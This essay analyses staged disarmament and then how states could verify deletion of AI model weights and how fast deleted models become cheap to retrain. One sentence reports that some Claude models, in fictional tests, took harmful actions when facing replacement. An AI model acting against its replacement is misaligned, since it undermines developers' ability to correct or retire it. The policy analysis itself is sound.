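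If each further step requires a bigger sacrifice than the one before, cooperation stops short of the best level for both players, however patient they are. In one of the paper's examples, players with a patience of 0.8 never get past 80 per cent of that level. Near the best level, one more joint step brings hardly any net gain, but a player who skips it still avoids the full sacrifice. This version of the model may fit nuclear weapons better, since a country's last ten warheads probably matter more to it than ten out of thousands.

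The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that each player sees exactly what the other has done and that both have the same gains and losses. A lead is worth extra points, but it never lets one side win a war. If an 80-missile lead would make an attack attractive, halving would be much too fast.

### Trouble at the last step

The halving schedule never reaches zero, so there is always another step to withhold. But real missiles come in whole numbers and treaties set final deadlines, so a real schedule has a last step. Suppose the two countries have ten missiles each after year 4 and must destroy all of them in year 5. A country that keeps its ten saves 20 points a year, and its rival has no later step to withhold in response, so neither country will destroy its last ten.

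If both countries expect this, the year 4 step becomes the last one that could matter, and they have the same reason to skip it. The same reasoning applies to year 3 and each earlier year, so neither country ever starts. Lockwood and Thomas point out that joint projects with a known final period can fail this way.

Governments have a reason to carry out the last step of a treaty if they could still lose something afterward, such as trade, aid or the next treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating START I when they destroyed their last INF missiles, so getting caught cheating could have put the new treaty at risk for either of them.

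Being able to rebuild also helps cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas studied what happens when players can undo a small percentage of their cooperation in each period. This makes cheating more tempting, but it also lets the victim punish the cheat more severely. When the percentage is small, the harsher punishment matters more. In cases like the missile example, it matters more at any percentage, and sufficiently patient players can go straight to full cooperation.

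The INF Treaty is an argument against making every step as permanent as possible. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept their missile factories, which may have made it safer to destroy the last missiles in 1991, because each country could have built more if the other had hidden some.

Checking also becomes harder as arsenals approach zero, when a few hidden warheads matter most. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons. So the final steps may require the most intrusive inspections, at a point when neither side has further steps left to withhold.

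### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention set a series of deadlines, counted from April 1997, for destroying the most dangerous chemical weapons. According to the text on the OPCW website, the order of destruction takes account of members' interest in "undiminished security" during the process.

| Deadline | Total destroyed | Added since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
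| April 2000 | 1 per cent | 1 point |
| April 2002 | 20 per cent | 19 points |
| April 2004 | 45 per cent | 25 points |
| April 2007 | 100 per cent | 55 points |

The steps get larger, whereas in the missile example they shrink. The early steps were small partly because members had to build and test their destruction plants and learn to run them safely. The slow start also protected cautious states, because a member that saw its rival stop in 2004 could still have had 55 per cent of its own stockpile. But it left more than half the destruction to the final three years, when there was no later deadline that members could threaten to miss if a rival stopped.

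Russia missed its first deadline for destroying chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In May 2000 the members merged Russia's 1 per cent target with the 20 per cent target for 2002 (Brugger, 2000, *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia*). Russia had destroyed none of its stockpile by the time the United States had destroyed more than 15 per cent of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Miss CWC Deadline*.

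The United States kept destroying its chemical weapons and met the 20 per cent deadline while Russia asked to finish in 2012. In the model, the United States would have stopped. The convention's executive council told Russia to do everything it could to meet its deadlines and urged donors to keep paying for the Russian work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deadlines Extended for Russian Chemical Demilitarization*. Both countries had to accept visits from council members in exchange for extending their deadlines to 2012 (Arms Control Association).

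The United States probably continued because it no longer wanted the weapons. In 1985, long before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the Army to destroy most of them. In the model, each side would prefer to keep its weapons, but a state that wants to get rid of them anyway risks much less by going first.

### The INF timetable

The United States and the Soviet Union had unequal arsenals to eliminate under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and each Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads. Soviet intermediate-range missiles (those with ranges above 1,000 kilometres) could carry roughly 2,100 warheads in total, compared with about 680 for the American ones.

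The treaty text, published by the U.S. Department of State, set a common ceiling for these missiles before requiring both sides to go to zero. After 29 months, each side's missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads, with at most 180 of those on deployed missiles. The Soviet Union therefore had to get rid of missiles carrying about 1,900 warheads, and the United States missiles carrying about 480. Each then had seven months to destroy its remaining missiles. This is closer to the model, since both sides made most of their cuts before the final stage.

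Other rules kept either side from saving its most useful weapons until last. When a country withdrew missiles for destruction, it had to withdraw complete units, such as an SS-20 regiment. The proportion of ballistic missiles, which reach their targets much faster than cruise missiles, could not rise above its November 1987 level.

The two countries put shorter-range missiles out of use before destroying them. They had 90 days to move all the deployed missiles and their launchers to elimination sites, but 18 months to destroy them. They had to send the missiles to sites at least 1,000 kilometres from the launchers. A country that changed its mind would have needed to bring them back together, and the other side might well have noticed.

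### Ways to share the risk

Rivals can reduce the danger of going first by acting at the same time. Destroying an arsenal takes months or years, so in practice they have to destroy matching small batches rather than everything at once. Lockwood and Thomas also studied a version of their model in which the players take turns. The players never do better by taking turns than by moving together, but if they are patient enough, they do almost as well. The country that goes first risks losing only one small step.

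A country can also make its own step depend on others finishing theirs. In August 1987 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to dismantle his country's 72 Pershing IA missiles if the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all of theirs.

Unequal rivals also have to decide what counts as a matching step. Suppose one has 1,000 missiles and the other 100.

| Rule for the first step | Larger arsenal afterwards | Smaller arsenal afterwards |
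|---|---|---|
| Each destroys 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Each destroys half | 500 | 50 |
| Both go down to 100 | 100 | 100 |

If one side has ten times as many weapons as the other and both destroy the same number, the larger side's advantage grows, reaching 19 to 1 when the smaller side has destroyed half its stockpile. Equal percentages leave the ratio unchanged, which is probably why they suited a worldwide convention whose members had stockpiles of very different sizes. A common ceiling in effect requires the larger side to cut first. The Soviet Union accepted such a ceiling in the INF Treaty because it wanted American missiles that could reach its territory removed from Europe.

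The Chemical Weapons Convention required owners of factories for the most dangerous agents to cut their production capacity in equal instalments, reaching an agreed ceiling by the end of the eighth year. They had to destroy the remaining capacity in the last two years (OPCW).

Outside money can reduce what a country loses by going first. In the missile example, suppose a third country pays each rival the equivalent of 1 point a year for every missile it destroys. The loss from giving up a missile falls from 2 points to 1, and *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each country can then safely destroy three-quarters of its missiles in the first year instead of half. The United States and other countries helped pay for the plants that destroyed Russia's chemical weapons, although Russia still fell behind schedule. Donors can also pay in instalments as inspectors confirm each step, so neither side gets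 far ahead of the other.

Rivals may also hand weapons or material to a third party until both are ready to destroy them. This removes the danger of a sudden reversal without either having to take the first permanent step. But the arrangement is temporary, because if the agreement collapses, the custodian has to decide whether to return what it holds. Both sides also have to trust the custodian, whereas Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, the country it had most reason to fear.

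### Ukraine: warheads for assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, along with the missiles and bombers that carried them. Ukraine also had several thousand shorter-range nuclear weapons, which it returned to Russia by May 1992.

In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms for the long-range warheads. Ukraine would send at least 200 to Russia within ten months, and in the same period Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations. This part of the bargain was well designed because both sides delivered in batches and Russia could not take back fuel that Ukraine had burned.

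Ukraine also wanted security, which nobody could deliver in batches. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum offered "assurances" rather than a guarantee of military help, and the signatories only had to consult one another if a dispute arose. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

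Ukraine had taken a permanent step in exchange for a promise that Russia could break. In 1999 and 2000, instead of destroying 11 heavy bombers and about 575 cruise missiles, it handed them to Russia to pay off gas debts. Russia has since fired missiles of the same type at Ukrainian cities.

Many experts reply that Ukraine never had a usable nuclear deterrent to give up. Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had no factory for making or servicing warheads, and Russian specialists had maintained those on its territory. Many of the missiles were designed to reach the United States and were poorly suited to hitting nearby parts of Russia. Keeping the weapons would also have had serious political consequences. Participants at the Wilton Park meeting noted that Ukraine could not have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-armed state.

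Ukraine lacked the launch codes for the warheads on its soil, but it had a large missile industry and many nuclear scientists. With enough time, its engineers might have bypassed the locks or reused the fissile material in new bombs. Russia might have attacked before they finished, and Western governments would probably have cut off aid. When Ukraine gave up the warheads, it therefore lost a chance to build a working deterrent, though trying would have carried considerable risk.

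This weakens the claim that disarmament caused the invasion. It matters less for the order of steps, because Ukraine could not recover the warheads, whatever they were worth, when Russia broke its promise. Ukraine might have bargained for more money or a firmer American commitment before the last warheads left, though it was almost bankrupt and had little time to hold out.

### Libya: a programme for better relations

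Libya had much less to give up. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that his country would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft flew out Libya's most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents. A ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes of other material in March 2004.

The rewards came later and in stages. The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But in March 2011, American, British and French aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect civilians during an uprising. Rebels killed him that October.

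Libya is a weaker example of a broken promise than Ukraine. Gaddafi received the better relations that Western governments had offered, and those governments had never agreed to tolerate attacks on Libyan civilians. The nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb, so keeping it would probably not have deterred the air strikes. Libya had also been slow to destroy its chemical weapons. Its deadline had moved to 2010, according to the Arms Control Association, and about half of its mustard agent remained when the uprising began.

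Days after the bombing of Libya started, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain with Libya had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons by then and has tested four more since.

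## Deleting AI model weights and proving it

Libya no longer had its most sensitive nuclear equipment once American aircraft had flown it out of the country, but a government that deletes a file of model weights may still have another copy. The first premise of front-loading, that the state has completed the act, is therefore harder to establish for AI models than for missiles or uranium.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Each copy works as well as the original, and a fast data-centre link, at 400 gigabits a second, could transfer the file in 20 seconds. Storing the drive takes almost no equipment or staff, while the Soviet Union needed heavy trucks, crews and shelters to keep its SS-20 missiles.

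Inspectors also cannot find an undeclared copy of the weights with a calculation like the uranium-235 balance that the IAEA used in South Africa, because copying a file uses up nothing they could measure later.

Developers also make many copies and versions of a model. They save the weights at intervals during training as *checkpoints*, copy the finished model to every group of servers that runs it, and often make smaller versions by rounding the weights. A treaty that covered only one file would leave all the others legal.

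### Three claims a state could make

A state that says it has deleted a model could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This copy was erased | Inspectors watch crews destroy the drive, or test the wiped machine | The file was a decoy |
| This facility holds no copy | A full inventory, then a wipe of every device at the same time | Someone hid a drive or carried one out beforehand |
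| No copy exists anywhere | Records of custody since training began, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | One copy left unnoticed |

Inspectors can check the first claim by examining an object in front of them, but checking the third directly would require searching every storage device in the world.

### Destroying the drive or the key

NIST, the US standards institute, described three levels of erasure in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines. *Clearing* a drive usually means overwriting everything a user can reach with ordinary commands. *Purging* puts the data beyond the reach of even a well-equipped laboratory but may leave the drive usable. *Destroying* ruins the drive as well, for example by melting it or burning it to ash. NIST advised against relying on shredding except for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely.

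Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives, which have spare memory that users cannot reach. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, but its user can reach only 900. Special commands can erase the rest, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. A rival government has little reason to trust the manufacturer, so destroying the drives would be more convincing. Drives also cost much less than the AI chips beside them.

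*Cryptographic erasure* is much faster. The owner encrypts the data before storing it. Destroying the key later takes a fraction of a second and leaves only unreadable data on the drive. NIST recommended this method only if the owner had encrypted all the data from the start and could destroy every copy of the key.

The second condition is a serious problem for a treaty. A typical strong key is only 32 bytes long, so someone could write it on a slip of paper, and proving that nobody has kept it is even harder than proving that nobody has kept a terabyte of weights. NIST's final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) are for organisations that want their data gone, but a treaty has to deal with owners who might want to keep it.

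Encryption would work better between rivals if each held part of the key from the beginning. Neither could then unlock the stored model alone, and either could make it useless by destroying its own part. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, which gives the operator a chance to save an unencrypted copy.

### Making a machine prove that it is empty

In a *proof of secure erasure*, an inspector makes a machine fill its memory with other data, leaving no room for the weights. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey of the engineering company Amodo Design, describes tests of this method for AI servers. It works like this:

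1. The inspector sends the machine a short random number.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers and writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The inspector asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and times each reply.
4. The inspector compares the replies with an independent calculation.

A machine that had kept some of the weights would be missing some of the numbers. If it had filled only 90 per cent of its memory with the numbers, each question would have a 10 per cent chance of being about a missing one, and the machine would have about a half a per cent chance of answering 50 questions correctly.

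The machine could try to recalculate a missing number when the inspector asked for it, so the method makes each number depend on many earlier ones. In Amodo's tests, recalculating a number took at least 65,536 steps, but the processor could do only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply.

From these tests, samdorey estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 AI server would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Wiping the disks too could take more than 24 hours, because they write slowly once their fast cache is full. Wiping the machines would still be quick compared with the four years Blue Grass took to destroy 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

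The inspector has to know how much memory the machine has. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment when the inspector's data fills all the memory the machine can write to, so a hidden drive would defeat the test.

The cheat could also defeat it by keeping the weights on one machine, storing the inspector's numbers on a neighbouring one and fetching those numbers when asked. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, proved that erasure can be secure even if the machine has an outside helper, provided communication with the helper is relatively slow.

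Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, estimates that fetching data from another server inside a data centre takes one or two millionths of a second, far less than the millisecond in Amodo's tests. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can tell two servers' memories apart by timing replies over a network. For now, inspectors would have to disconnect each machine or wipe all of them at once, along with the network switches, which also have memory.

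A small part of each machine's memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the software that does the wiping. Amodo hopes to keep this part below about one gigabyte, which is far too little for a large model. But a thousand machines with a gigabyte each could together hold a one-terabyte model, so inspectors of a large data centre would also need to check what was in the unwiped memory.

### Hashes, logs and witnesses

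A *hash* is a short code, calculated from a file, that identifies that file. If a developer gives inspectors a model's hash when training finishes, they can later confirm, without seeing the weights, that the file the developer offers for deletion is the same one. This guards against the developer deleting an old or worthless file instead.

Hashes are much less useful for finding hidden copies. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash but leaves the model working just as well. Encrypting the file also changes the hash.

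The hash also cannot show that the registered file was the real model. Inspectors would need to run that file and compare it with the model the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this in a secure part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

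Access logs can record who opened or copied a file, and when. Inspectors might use them to find a backup that the developer forgot to declare. But the developer usually controls the logs and could delete an entry or copy the file on a machine that keeps no log.

People may be the best source of information about copies that inspectors cannot find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six layers of verification. The first two are fairly simple and have precedents, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Hidden weights are therefore harder to expose this way than a secret missile factory, because one person can copy a file but a factory needs hundreds of workers.

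### The Guardian's laptops

In July 2013 the British government made *The Guardian* destroy computers containing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched and filmed as editors broke up the machines with angle grinders and drills. The work took more than three hours, according to The Intercept's *The Way GCHQ Obliterated The Guardian’s Laptops* (2015). Two technologists who later examined the remains found that GCHQ had made the editors destroy even the keyboard and trackpad chips, which can store small amounts of data.

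GCHQ could be almost certain that those copies were gone. But others remained in Brazil and the United States, and the editor, Alan Rusbridger, called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism", as DW's *Muzzling the press* reported. Examining the wreckage in London more closely could not have revealed whether other copies existed, because it would have looked the same either way.

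*Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server holding ordinary data cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying leaves nothing to detect. The paper proposes a way around this using quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. That might help a customer who wants a company to delete data it stored for them, but it would not help with model weights, because the developer has them in ordinary form from the moment it trains the model.

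Governments would therefore have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Both figures were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

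### Custody from the start of training

Inspectors would have much stronger evidence that a model had been deleted if their monitoring had started before it was trained. They could check the data centre beforehand, then monitor everything that left it. If no copy of the weights had left and they later wiped all the storage in the building, no copy would exist anywhere.

Cankaya suggests that developers register a hash of every checkpoint with at least one independent body. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every data cable into or out of an AI cluster. These would send hashes of all the traffic to an auditor, who could later demand the original data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. The data would have to match the hash, so the developer could not easily invent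 an innocent version afterwards. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Large models' weights are slow to leak through a hidden channel because the files are so big. Leaking a one-terabyte file would take about three months at one megabit a second and about 250 years at one kilobit a second. Inspectors therefore don't have to stop every tiny leak, as long as they keep the combined rate low. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a copy on a drive.

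Custody would be hardest for models in wide use, because companies run copies in many data centres. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. To make this practical, a developer might have to limit a model to a few sites, which would restrict how many customers it could serve.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build several independent layers of verification, but say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. If a model already exists, inspectors would also have to rely on the developer's records and staff to trace its custody for the period before they arrived.

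### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data so that they cannot profit from it. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) lists five such settlements, from Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023.

The FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, gave the company 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" using facial or other biometric data that it had collected from the app's users. This wording would also be useful in a treaty because it covers altered versions of a model as well as the original file.

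The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement and submit a sworn compliance report a year later. The company also had to keep records and had ten days to answer any further questions. FTC staff could pose as customers, use their legal powers to demand evidence, and interview employees who agreed to talk. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models.

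The FTC also received a deletion certificate from the facial-recognition company Clarifai in April 2026. Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It had received the photos in 2014, so it had nearly 12 years to use them. The FTC had settled with OkCupid and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*).

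This system relies mostly on the threat of punishment. An executive who lies under oath can go to prison, and a company that secretly keeps a banned model would risk exposure if it sold the model. Neither threat would deter a government much, because it could protect the officials who lied and use a hidden model for cyberattacks or weapons research without selling it.

Even within the United States, the FTC may use deletion as a remedy less often in future. Commissioner Mark Meador said in spring 2026 that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available.

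### Promises to keep old models

Some developers are moving towards preserving weights instead of deleting them. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

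Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons for preserving model weights. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can learn from comparing them with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when facing replacement, and Anthropic hoped preservation would make this less likely. The most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

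Anthropic said it was preserving model weights to ensure "we aren't irreversibly closing any doors". A front-loaded treaty would aim to remove some options permanently. Anthropic also called preservation a small, low-cost step, which suggests that a state would have to spend little to keep a forbidden model.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

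A government could override such a pledge by law. Negotiators might also let developers store encrypted weights with a trusted third party instead of deleting them. Developers would accept this more easily, but the weights would still exist in the third party's custody.

### Published weights

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These *open-weight* models include DeepSeek-R1, which already exceeds the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. DeepSeek posted a more recent one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in April 2026 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites the accompanying technical report.

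If DeepSeek deleted all its own copies of V4-Pro, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. Hugging Face could remove the model's page, but it could not delete the copies on its users' computers. Many of those users are in other countries, and nobody has a complete list of who has passed copies to whom.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating.

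A treaty could still ban new downloads or limit who may run a published model at scale, since that takes many AI chips. But these restrictions would bind a state only while it stayed in the treaty. Deletion can have a lasting effect only on models whose weights have stayed private, so an agreement that relied on it would also need to stop developers from publishing the weights first.

### Removing one capability

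Developers may prefer to remove a dangerous capability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make nerve agents, and keep the rest of the model. Researchers call this *unlearning*. In nuclear treaty terms, it is conversion rather than elimination.

Removing a subject from a trained model is hard to do well because the model does not store each subject in a separate place. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technology in AI, explains that a model's weights are a complex mixture of everything in the training data. A developer could remove the material on that subject from the data and retrain the model, but that may take months.

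Privacy law faces the same difficulty with personal facts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that deleting a record is not enough if the model can still infer the erased fact from what remains. It says regulators have so far accepted only one remedy, which is to filter the model's output. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the filter.

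Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that unlearning does not last, because someone with the weights can often restore much of the lost capability with modest further training. The instructions that developers train models to follow are not a reliable substitute, because, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing them.

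Unlearning therefore has the same weaknesses as the B-52H conversions. Inspectors can test whether a model still answers dangerous questions, but a model that fails to answer may still contain the knowledge. The owner may also be able to reverse the change quickly. If a treaty let developers keep models altered this way, inspectors would have to keep guarding the weights.

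## The falling cost of training a deleted model again

Even if inspectors could prove that every copy of a model had been deleted, its developer could train it again, so the weights may not be the bottleneck that front-loading needs. Deletion leaves most of what produced the weights in place, and the computation needed to retrain the model gets cheaper every year.

### What deletion leaves in place

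Developers train a large language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by *reinforcement learning*, which means rewarding the model when it succeeds at a task. A developer needs five things to repeat both stages.

| What the developer needs | Effect of deleting the weights |
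|---|---|
| Method: the model's design, training code and settings | None |
| Data: documents, worked problems and practice tasks | None |
| Computation: AI chips and electricity | The chips remain, but the developer has to run them all over again |
| Staff | None at first, though skills fade if people stop doing this work |
| Outputs of other models to learn from | Saved outputs remain, but the deleted model can't produce new ones |

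A developer that trains a deleted model again therefore mainly has to pay for the computation. A treaty could also order developers to delete their code and data, but inspectors would have to worry about hidden copies of those files too.

Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which can take far less computation than learning from raw text. An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the computation spent on the teacher, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Anson Ho. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

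A developer that deleted a model but saved millions of its answers could use them to train a replacement cheaply. It could also use answers from a rival's model or a published one. This method, called distillation, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce and does little to produce new ones. If all countries deleted their best models and the saved answers at the same time, only weaker models would remain to train from. A joint deletion would therefore raise the cost of retraining more than a deletion by one country would.

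### A formula for the cost

The cost of the computation after *t* years is:

cost after *t* years = original cost ÷ (*a* × *h*)ᵗ

Here *a* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and *h* is the yearly gain in computation per dollar as chips improve. If *a* is 3, reaching a given capability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier.

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of *a* = 3 in the MIRI draft. If we assume *h* is 1.4, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. The table compares this with a case where a treaty restricts research and chips so tightly that *a* is only 1.2 and *h* is 1. The original training run cost $100 million.

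| Years after deletion | Cost if *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4 | Cost if *a* = 1.2 and *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.8 million | $83.3 million |
| 2 | $5.7 million | $69.4 million |
| 3 | $1.35 million | $57.9 million |
| 5 | $77,000 | $40.2 million |

Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. At top speed, the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years at *a* = 3, training an equally capable model would take 1/27 as much computation, so the same chips could do it in about 27 days. Real training runs reach perhaps half of top speed, which would double both times.

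### Estimates of the yearly gain

The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho led. It fitted statistical models to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The study covered only pretraining. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Ho takes seriously a critic's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

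Later studies include newer models, and most find faster gains. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, used a simple method:

1. Choose a level of capability, measured by an average score on ten tests.
2. Find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training computation than any before.
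3. Fit a line through these models to see how fast the computation fell.
4. Repeat for other levels and combine the results.

For models released from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average fall was 57-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. But the results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, because a few unusual models can greatly change the slope of a fitted line. After considering other evidence, Scher gave a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

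*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, put models that had taken different tests on one scale. It then estimated how much more capable newer models were than their training computation alone would predict. Its main estimate was a sixfold gain each year. Scher objects that the study used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, to work out how capability grows with computation.

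*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is only indirect evidence about training, because it measures the cost of using a model.

In a 2026 survey, Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

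The next table applies the formula to these estimates. It uses *h* = 1.5, the long-run yearly gain in computation per dollar given in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), instead of the assumed 1.4.

| Estimate of *a* | Range | Cost of a $100 million model after three years | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Epoch AI, 2024) | 1.5 to 64 | $1.1 million | 27 days |
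| 3.22 (prices) | 1.54 to 6.75 | $890,000 | 22 days |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2 to 50 | $140,000 | 3 days |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 2 to 50 | $30,000 | 17 hours |
| 20 (Scher's best guess) | 2 to 200 | $3,700 | 2 hours |

The lowest costs are doubtful as literal figures because they assume that a rate measured over about two years will continue for another three, and they count only the final training run. But even *a* = 2, the low end of several ranges, would cut a $100 million cost to $3.7 million.

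Comparing individual models does not settle which estimate is right. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training computation and did better on tests. That is roughly a 40-fold gain a year. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its much better gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used the same amount of computation. This suggests a gain of only two- to fivefold a year.

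Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured *catch-up*, the fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This is the right kind of measure for retraining a deleted model. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leading models' outputs.

For the same reason, Scher's rates may be too high for a world in which a treaty had removed those leading models. Training estimates usually count the student's computation but not the teacher's. A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong added that developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. The critic also argued that recent "reasoning" models do more computation each time someone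 uses them, so some of the apparent saving in training is offset by more computation in use. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that *a* is the same for large and small training runs, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the newer features of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the features they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the remaining improvements gave another gain of less than tenfold. The 2024 Epoch AI study, by contrast, implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

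They attribute the gap to improvements that help large models much more than small ones. The most important is the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments it needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continues, the advantage would be much larger at the size of commercial models. But their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and their conclusions extend to 10²³, so they assume the trend holds for runs 100,000 times larger.

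*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates from this work that only about a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 9 per cent a year, was independent of scale. With *a* = 1.09 and *h* = 1.5, a $100 million model would still cost about $23 million after three years, and most of the saving would come from cheaper chips.

If algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, a deleted model would be harder to recreate cheaply, because spending less means using a smaller run, where the improvements help less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also prevent any efficiency gains that depend on larger runs.

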